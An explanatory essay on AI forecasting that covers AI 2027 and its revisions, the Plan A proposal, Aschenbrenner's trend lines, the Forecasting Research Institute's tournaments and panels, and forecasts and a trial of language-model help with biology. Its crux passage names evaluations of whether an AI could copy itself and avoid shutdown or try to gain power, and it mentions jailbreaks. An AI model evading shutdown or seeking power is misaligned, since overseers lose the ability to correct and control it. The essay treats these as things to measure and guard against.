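FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had supplied independent estimates for the project, looked at events instead of numbers. In the story, a model becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to program. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds a close parallel in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in similar terms and gave to only about 40 organisations. FutureSearch also observed that China, which plays a major part in the story, had done little of note in the first year. It acknowledged that nobody can count how many details of a story came true or measure how close they were. A long, detailed story will match some of the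 news by chance, and readers remember the matches.

The writers' own forecasts changed in the meantime. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 when it published. He said in Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* that progress during 2025 had been "somewhat slower" than the team predicted. By January 2026, his median forecast for when programming would be automated was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

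Marcus said that the apocalypse had been officially postponed and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt he had been sold "a bill of goods". The AI Futures Project thanks Marcus as a reviewer of AI 2027, so he had read the scenario before it came out.

The revision was smaller than this reaction suggests. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* notes that the team had called 2027 its "most likely" guess and that some members had always expected a later date. Marcus concluded that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term. But Lifland told AXRP that even after the revision, Kokotajlo saw about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, more than a year before that term ends.

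In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland again moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively. They had found that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to automate programming. FutureSearch's forecast, the most cautious of the original group, moved from 2032 to 2031.

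A planner who had followed each revision to Kokotajlo's median forecast would have changed plans twice in a year and ended up close to the original plan. Krishnan's reaction is harder to undo, because an official who feels misled by one revision has little reason to trust later ones.

### Crying wolf

Marcus Abramovitch fears the same reaction on a much larger scale. He was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold and now opposes further charitable funding for forecasting. He expects the scenario's boldest predictions to fail even if the timeline is doubled, and thinks people in AI safety will then look silly, like the boy who cried wolf.

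Abramovitch picked two predictions from AI 2027 that are easy to check. The first is that by June 2027, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The second is that by early 2030, the robot economy has spread over large parts of the ocean. He said he would bet that it will cover less than 20 per cent of the ocean at the end of 2032.

Lifland said he was worried about this too, but very unsure how much it mattered. If human researchers become useless in 2030, that will have taken a little more than twice as long as in the scenario, and he guessed that many people would still give the writers some credit. Most of the discussion he had seen so far was about whether events were moving in the scenario's direction, and few people had treated it as a confident prediction of a date. He granted that this could change once events stopped resembling the scenario. He gave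 the prediction about robots and the ocean about a one in three chance, so he too expects it to fail.

*AI 2027* published probabilities, unlike the boy who cried wolf, who never tells the villagers how likely he thinks a wolf is. Its writers also took bets. Diego Basch, for instance, wins $100 from them if no superhuman coder exists by the end of 2028 and pays them $100 if one does. But the title gives a year without a probability, and Lifland thinks it contributed to readers' fixation on that year. Krishnan's anger suggests that the probabilities do little to protect the writers from criticism by people who remember only the title.

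If the danger arrives in 2031, officials who remember 2027 passing quietly will have a reason to distrust and ignore the next warning when it is most accurate. The forecast would then have made them more willing to adopt safety work in 2025 but less willing in 2031, when it mattered most. Any estimate of the size of either change would be a guess.

### From forecast to plan

Other readers complained that the field had plenty of forecasts but too few plans for when politicians suddenly want to act. One of them admired the *AI 2027* team but thought it spent too much time on long documents and too little on policy proposals and a presence in Washington. Elmore made a similar point about AI safety messages in general, arguing that people learn from them that superintelligence is coming but are left to work out what to do about it.

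The team spent most of the next year on a plan called Plan A, which it published in July 2026 in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The team expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive. Under Plan A, the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries don't trust each other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. AI then improves within shared limits until it matches the best human minds in the mid-2030s. It stays at that level for years while AI systems in closely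 guarded data centres work on how to make a superintelligence safe. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy computing power that the other built under it, for instance with kill switches, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The inspection equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

Here the design of a policy depends on a forecast. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a government that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion with them, so the deal can safely last about that long. If it took only three years, under this plan a government that cheated would take the lead.

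The team's estimate of a decade may be too optimistic. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, in less than four years the hidden chips will be able to do what all the chips do now. The estimate therefore holds only if algorithmic progress is much slower under the deal, or if an intelligence explosion needs far more computation than the world has today. The model has to be roughly right for this use, though it didn't have to be to alarm a vice president.

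The writers had also moved from predicting to recommending. This may be partly because they had tried and failed to write a more robust good ending for *AI 2027*, which Plan A provides, but they don't say so.

No government has to adopt Plan A. Kokotajlo told the Washington Post that an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas like Plan A will be part of the public debate by then. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have already attacked the plan. Some readers on the other side asked why the two governments wouldn't simply dismantle the chip factories. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) invited supporters of rival proposals to write them out as scenarios too, because contradictions can go unnoticed in a plan that nobody has worked through step by step. The proposals he links to include *Situational Awareness*.

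### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Aschenbrenner argued mainly by extending trends. In four years, OpenAI's models had gone from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschool child, to GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He estimated that the computing power behind the largest models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", or letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools. He argued that a similar jump by 2027 would produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job, and that hundreds of millions of copies could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

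Aschenbrenner's growth rate has held up well. It is close to the rate in the later data that revealed Cotra's error, but he had used Epoch AI's earlier estimates, so the agreement isn't independent. His weaker step is converting computation into a school age, because no trend line shows how much more capable a model will become with ten times the computation.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay. Three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade, and the scorecard argues that this affects the core of the essay's geopolitics. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their secrets so that China couldn't catch up. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, guarding the best one protects a much smaller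 lead.

He also predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he approved of this. He didn't think startups could keep out Chinese spies, or that a private company should control something so powerful. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. The timing and content are consistent with the commissioners having taken the idea from Aschenbrenner, but that is conjecture, since the comparison with the atomic bomb was common by then.

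Aschenbrenner set up an investment firm with the same name as his essay to profit from the changes he had forecast. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and that its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. This is the clearest case of either forecast influencing where money went, and it went into companies that gain from AI.

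### Do short timelines speed up the race?

Titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* models, could not see why people in AI safety want the public to believe that timelines are short. In a comment on Elmore's post in April 2025, titotal argued that an investor who believes this but doesn't care about the danger will rush to put money into AI, which shortens timelines and makes the race more dangerous.

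Ben West of METR, the corresponding author of the paper that introduced the time horizon, replied that he had worried about this effect before the paper came out but didn't think it had happened. He had met hardly anyone who sincerely believed that AI companies would soon be able to impose a global dictatorship and was calm about it. Investors who seemed calm usually expected only that the companies' revenue would grow a hundredfold. Most venture capital firms are also too small to invest in the leading AI companies, so they fund startups that build products on existing models. West granted that this might still shorten timelines, but thought it very different from funding the leading companies. In his experience, getting people to take short timelines seriously was nearly the same as getting them to care about AI risk.

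West acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company such as Nvidia, and though he hadn't noticed its price jump when METR published, he found it hard to say whether there was an effect. The people who contact him are also not a random sample of investors. Someone like Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment group SoftBank, probably thinks he has better information than METR and wouldn't call. West added that such an investor wouldn't be influenced by METR's paper either, so publishing it would do little harm.

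He was also writing less than a month after the paper came out, before Wall Street took up METR's chart. Aschenbrenner is also a counterexample to West's main claim, because he takes short timelines and the danger seriously and runs a fund that bets on AI. His investors may share his fears, but they didn't need to share them to invest.

A forecast would have to move a large part of the world's AI investment before it shortened timelines noticeably. If affordable computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, spending 1 per cent more brings a training run of a given size forward by about three days, and doubling the spending brings it forward by six and a half months. Aschenbrenner's fund can't have shortened timelines much, especially since a fund that buys existing shares pays other shareholders and not the company. Marcus thinks such forecasts help companies raise the huge sums they need by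 serving as free "marketing materials", but he doesn't name an investor who gave more because of *AI 2027*.

A forecast could do more harm through politics, where one official can remove a safeguard without spending anything. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* mentions critics who fear dramatic timelines will encourage recklessness in the name of winning. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* blames the way the scenario was written. Gyges thought the techno-thriller material about China drowned out the case for safety, and that only readers already committed to AI safety would think safety was the most important part.

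Vance answered Douthat as Gyges would predict, but he had his own reasons for that answer. *AI 2027* mostly gives an official who fears China a reason to hurry, whereas Plan A could give the same official a reason to negotiate. In Astral Codex Ten's account, China would accept a deal partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie, while America would get inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

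## Experiments on whether forecasts change minds

Vance had a settled view of China before he read *AI 2027*, so his answer to Douthat doesn't show whether the scenario changed his mind. An experiment can test persuasion more directly, because the researcher decides who sees which forecast and then compares the groups.

### The same text with different dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran such an experiment on 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the design. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The text put the arrival of this "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their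 own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of these policies, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Journal of Politics* article, *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (UC Merced, 2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, they found a modest rise in concern about unemployment but no change in policy preferences. Readers' estimates of when automation would come hardly changed. Of the three texts, only the one giving 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found that year more believable. This doesn't prove that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, since the difference between the two may be noise.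 But nothing in the results suggests that an earlier date is more persuasive.

The date made little difference, as one would expect of persuasion. But the whole effect was small and limited to worry, which counts against the persuasion claim.

The experiment could have missed small effects. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people. For a policy that about half of the public supports, the difference in support between two groups of that size has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Campaigners would be very pleased with a five-point rise, but a true rise of that size would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time.

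Menon and Zhang also surveyed each person only once, so they could not see whether opinions shifted later, and their text was about jobs. Someone unmoved by a forecast of unemployment might react differently to a forecast of catastrophe, or to a well-told story that lasts an hour. The public has also changed since 2024. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 the average American worker saw a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The same texts would now reach people who have already thought about the question. Officials, unlike survey respondents, can also ask for a briefing and question the forecaster.

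### Four months of paid argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made forecasts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, explained them in writing and discussed them in teams. The tournament had no control group, but FRI could compare people's forecasts before and after the discussion.

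Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with AI specialists putting the risk of extinction from it at 3 per cent and superforecasters at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

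Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, which carries less risk of embarrassment when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everybody else was about the distant future.

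Some participants blamed the format. One said that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and wanted calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One superforecaster recalled a single clear success in arguing for AI's importance. The other person didn't see how a machine could understand causality, and a reference to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, convinced them that the problem might be solvable.

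People without settled views are much easier to sway, though perhaps not in a useful way. FRI also surveyed the public, whose estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the question asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage. An estimate this sensitive to wording could change a lot after someone reads a forecast, even if they learned nothing from it.

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI. The groups differed only when allocating $50 billion from scratch. In that case, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first. So resolving the eightfold disagreement would have taught a funder something about AI risk, but it wouldn't have changed which cause got the largest share of the next grant.

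### Scoring the questions that could settle it

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and AI as the only topic. It recruited 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

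The project's main task was to find cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. Participants gave the probability of each answer and said what they would believe about catastrophe if it came true. The Forecasting Research Institute then compared the question with an oracle that reveals whether AI causes the catastrophe. Its published examples fit the standard measure of uncertainty, entropy:

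$$\text{share} = \frac{H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0)}{H(p)}$$

$$H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

Here $p$ is the person's current probability of catastrophe, $q$ is the chance that the answer is yes, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and a no. The numerator is the expected reduction in uncertainty from learning the answer, and the denominator is the reduction from consulting the oracle.

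| Participant | Now | Chance of yes | After yes | After no | Share of the oracle's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 9% |

At least half of the participants in each group found a question about this informative, which is a fair amount for one event before 2030. But the most informative questions were mostly different for the two groups, so much of the evidence that would change one group's views would not change the other's. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or an AI observed trying to gain power.

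FRI's other score measured how far a question should narrow the gap between the groups. Suppose that both sides give a yes the same chance, $r$. Write $c$ and $s$ for the concerned and sceptical probabilities of catastrophe, with subscripts as before. The expected gap after the answer is

$$r(c_1 - s_1) + (1-r)(c_0 - s_0) = c - s$$

which is the gap they started with, because each side's present belief is already the average of its possible later ones. Unless the answer would make the sceptics the more worried side, a question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the groups disagree about the answer. This is why forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores were no help. Both sides in the tournament had expected about the same scores.

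The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said they would take a real demonstration seriously. If they meant it, an evaluation that finds a dangerous ability could persuade them where a forecast of it had failed. An evaluation that finds no such ability would also reassure the concerned.

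A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive would probably not have changed either group's views much, since both already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100 (90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned). They disagreed about what would happen after it arrived. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

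Even a large change in belief may not change a decision. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing most of humanity, because both were "too damn high". Another of the most informative questions, for both groups, was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. A forecast that convinces a few respected people may therefore persuade more people than its arguments alone would.

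### How accurate the panels have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to AI advances that later happened. By 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
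| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results are poor, but they count for less than four separate mistakes because all four were affected by language models improving faster than expected. Participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

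Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median showed no sign of beating the trend rule. A planner in 2022 who wanted a date for some AI capability might therefore have done as well by extending the current trend.

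FRI also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk by 2100. The superforecasters' worse record on AI is therefore weak evidence that they are wrong about extinction. A funder can't yet use FRI's results to decide whose long-range estimates to trust.

The tournament's forecasts of computing inputs were low too. In an analysis with FRI, Hadshar compared them with the inputs to a timeline model that Epoch AI published in May 2023. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6 to 11 per cent a year, whereas Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 per cent. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive run of 2024 was $35 million, less than the $60 million Epoch AI estimated for 2023. Their forecasts of algorithmic progress came from a question about image recognition, the same narrow measure that misled Cotra.

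The model gave a median arrival date for transformative AI of 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters doubted even the date their own inputs produced. Those inputs implied a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked them directly, using a definition based on very fast economic growth, they said 3.75 per cent. Better data on spending would have corrected the inputs, but it might have done little to change the superforecasters' direct forecast, which rested on something else.

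In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Late that year, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

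The forecasts for METR's time horizon also soon looked too low. In a survey that opened in April 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate would be about three and a half hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes to its chart. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which would take less than ten months even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months. Progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

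The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report for LEAP after titotal, who also criticized the *AI 2027* models, showed that the institute had misinterpreted a question about what the LEAP panel would later conclude.

Unlike the tournament's participants, the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel have moved closer to agreement. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months, even though nobody had paid them to persuade each other. LEAP asked different people a different question from the tournament's, and three-quarters of those who answered twice moved by less than a point. Still, the most likely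 cause of the change is that they watched AI improve.

These panels have mostly predicted AI progress later than it came, so a planner can shift their dates earlier. But the record is too short to show by how much. The correction is therefore not much use for choices that would change if the date moved by a year or two, such as whether to fund quick safeguards or slow research.

### The call for better benchmarks

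In November 2023, four months after FRI published the tournament's results, Open Philanthropy called for new benchmarks. It offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for tests of how well AI agents do consequential work, such as tasks that take a professional several hours. FRI says the tournament partly inspired the call.

The call's text supports FRI's claim. Open Philanthropy wrote that people with different starting intuitions draw different conclusions from existing benchmarks and that debate rarely resolves their disagreements, and gave the tournament as its example. It also cited the collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, then unpublished, as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change minds. Open Philanthropy knew the findings early because it had paid for that project and its staff had suggested some participants.

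FRI's influence is clearest in the benchmarks the foundation asked applicants to build. A high score should make a sceptic much more open to the possibility of extreme risks soon, and a low score should reassure somebody who fears them, which is very close to FRI's idea of a crux. FRI's errors about when benchmarks would saturate did little harm, because benchmarks that saturate sooner than predicted need replacing sooner.

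But without FRI, the foundation would probably have paid for harder tests anyway, perhaps with less insistence that they be able to change a sceptic's mind. The call, which Ajeya Cotra led, also cites several academic critics of existing benchmarks and names tests by METR and Anthropic as examples of what the foundation wanted. Much of the foundation's view came from informal conversations with AI researchers. The call excluded new forecasting tournaments from funding, and the foundation asked for agent benchmarks again in a later call, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*.

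## Forecasts of biological risk and the choice of safeguards

FRI has mostly asked its panels when AI will reach some level of ability. In 2025 it also asked biologists and forecasters how much language models would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and how much particular safeguards would lower it. Forecasts about safeguards are about as directly useful as forecasts get for a company or government deciding what to do.

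### What the panel expected

FRI recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put this baseline risk at 0.3 per cent. The panel then re-estimated the risk for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained a particular ability. In one of them, a model matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The median expert thought that if this happened by early 2026, the risk in 2028 would be 1.5 per cent, five times the baseline. The superforecasters gave similar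 answers.

FRI asked the panel to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert's estimate of the risk was then 1.25 per cent. FRI next asked the panel to assume two sets of safeguards as well. AI companies would keep their leading models closed, so that nobody could download them, and would protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Major economies would require companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their customers and orders. With both sets in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

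$$\frac{1.25-0.4}{1.25} = 68\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1.25-0.4}{1.25-0.3} \approx 89\%$$

The safeguards therefore remove about two-thirds of the total risk in this scenario and nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI added.

The panel thought the risk would be slightly higher if a model did well on a test than if half of non-experts could actually make a virus, even though the second sounds much worse. This may be because a model that passes the test might also help trained biologists, who are more dangerous than novices, or the difference may just be noise. Either way, small differences between the panel's estimates don't mean much.

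The panel was also badly wrong about timing. Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to test o3, and thought models had probably reached another of the 13 abilities too.

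### Why the effect of a safeguard can matter more than a date

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else is true. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that costs $C$ a year. Its net benefit is

$$(r_0 - r_1) \times D - C$$

where $r_0$ is the annual risk without the safeguard, $r_1$ is the risk with it, and $D$ is the harm an epidemic would do. In the panel's scenario, $r_0 - r_1$ is 0.85 percentage points and $D$ is at least 100,000 deaths, so the two sets of measures would save at least 850 lives a year on average. The government can do the same calculation for a rival safeguard and buy the better one. A forecast that AI will reach the dangerous ability in 2031 tells it when $r_0$ will rise, but nothing about which safeguard to buy.

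A government can also test models for a capability instead of relying on a forecast of when it will arrive. An official who relied on the panel's dates might have put off any response to the virology test until 2030, while one who used only the panel's conditional estimate and had each new model tested would have known in 2025 that the condition had been met.

The comparison between safeguards can also remain valid when the forecasts contain large errors. If all the panel's probabilities are ten times too high, the safeguards still remove 68 per cent of the risk. The choice between two safeguards that cost the same depends only on their relative effects.

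Whether to spend anything at all does depend on the absolute level of risk, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In a later FRI survey with a slightly broader definition of the disaster, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter were at or above 1 per cent. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those figures imply averages of five and 1,000 deaths a year, a range too wide for any government to set a budget from.

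A forecast of risk conditional on a law that makes DNA companies screen their orders may not show the effect of the law itself. Governments that pass such a law may also be more careful in other ways, or may be reacting to an attack that has already happened. To be useful for policy, forecasters have to estimate the risk if the law were introduced and everything else stayed the same, which is harder than it sounds.

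The 0.4 per cent estimate also applies only to the whole package of safeguards, so a legislature that can pass a screening law but can't stop companies from releasing downloadable models should expect less protection.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether language models help beginners in a laboratory. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used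 AI.

Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. It would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

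The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely. People in the AI group did tend to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

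Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is a limited guide to the danger. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But the participants were beginners at using AI as well as at biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for the most advanced models, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

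Active Site also asked FRI to collect forecasts before anyone knew the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
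| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although there were only 17 of them. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI will do on tests, but here they overestimated how much it would help people. A planner who assumed that AI always advances faster than forecasters expect would have overestimated that help even more.

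### What the trial and the forecasts could each find out

The models available to novices when the trial began in June included o3, which had matched the virologists in April. The novices therefore had access to the ability that the panel had associated with a fivefold rise in risk, but they still did no better on the main measure. No forecast could have established this. The trial shows that a model's score on a test of expert knowledge is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with it. The panel's figure of 1.5 per cent could still be right, because the greater danger may come from people with some training.

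FRI's own surveys support the same conclusion. The condition had been met by April 2025, so if the panel's conditional estimate was right, forecasters surveyed after that should have put the baseline risk for 2028 at around 1.5 per cent. But the 77 forecasters in the later survey gave a median of 0.3 per cent, the same as before. They were different people, and their definition also counted outbreaks that do a trillion dollars of damage, which should, if anything, have raised their estimates. Perhaps the test seemed less alarming once a model had passed it and nothing terrible had followed.

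Estimates based on practical ability have been more accurate. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models.

| What forecasters assumed | Median annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| *2025 panel (experts)* | |
| No further assumption | 0.3% |
| A model matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
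| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |
| *Survey about the trial (all forecasters)* | |
| No further assumption, before the results | 0.3% |
| No further assumption, after the results | 0.2% |
| Repeat trial: 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| Repeat trial: 50% succeed at the core tasks | 1.3% |

The two surveys gave almost the same risk, 1.25 and 1.3 per cent, if about half of novices can do this kind of work. The tasks were not identical, and the agreement may be partly luck. Still, a conditional forecast meant to guide a decision should probably use a condition close to the harm, such as what people manage to do in a laboratory, rather than a test score.

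The trial's actual results changed the forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The estimates also moved closer together, although by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results.

The forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. If they are right, a repeat is unlikely to produce a surprise, but they were very wrong about the first trial and could be wrong again. If 25 per cent succeeded, the median estimate of the risk would roughly double. That could determine whether an expensive safeguard is worth its cost, but it would make little difference to a cheap one that is worth having at either level of risk.

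A trial alone isn't enough to estimate the risk of an epidemic, which also depends on how many people would try to cause one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quotes David Manheim, who founded a group that studies long-term risks, saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do rarely have the skill. A teaching exercise with paid volunteers can't show how many such people there are, or whether a screening law would stop them.

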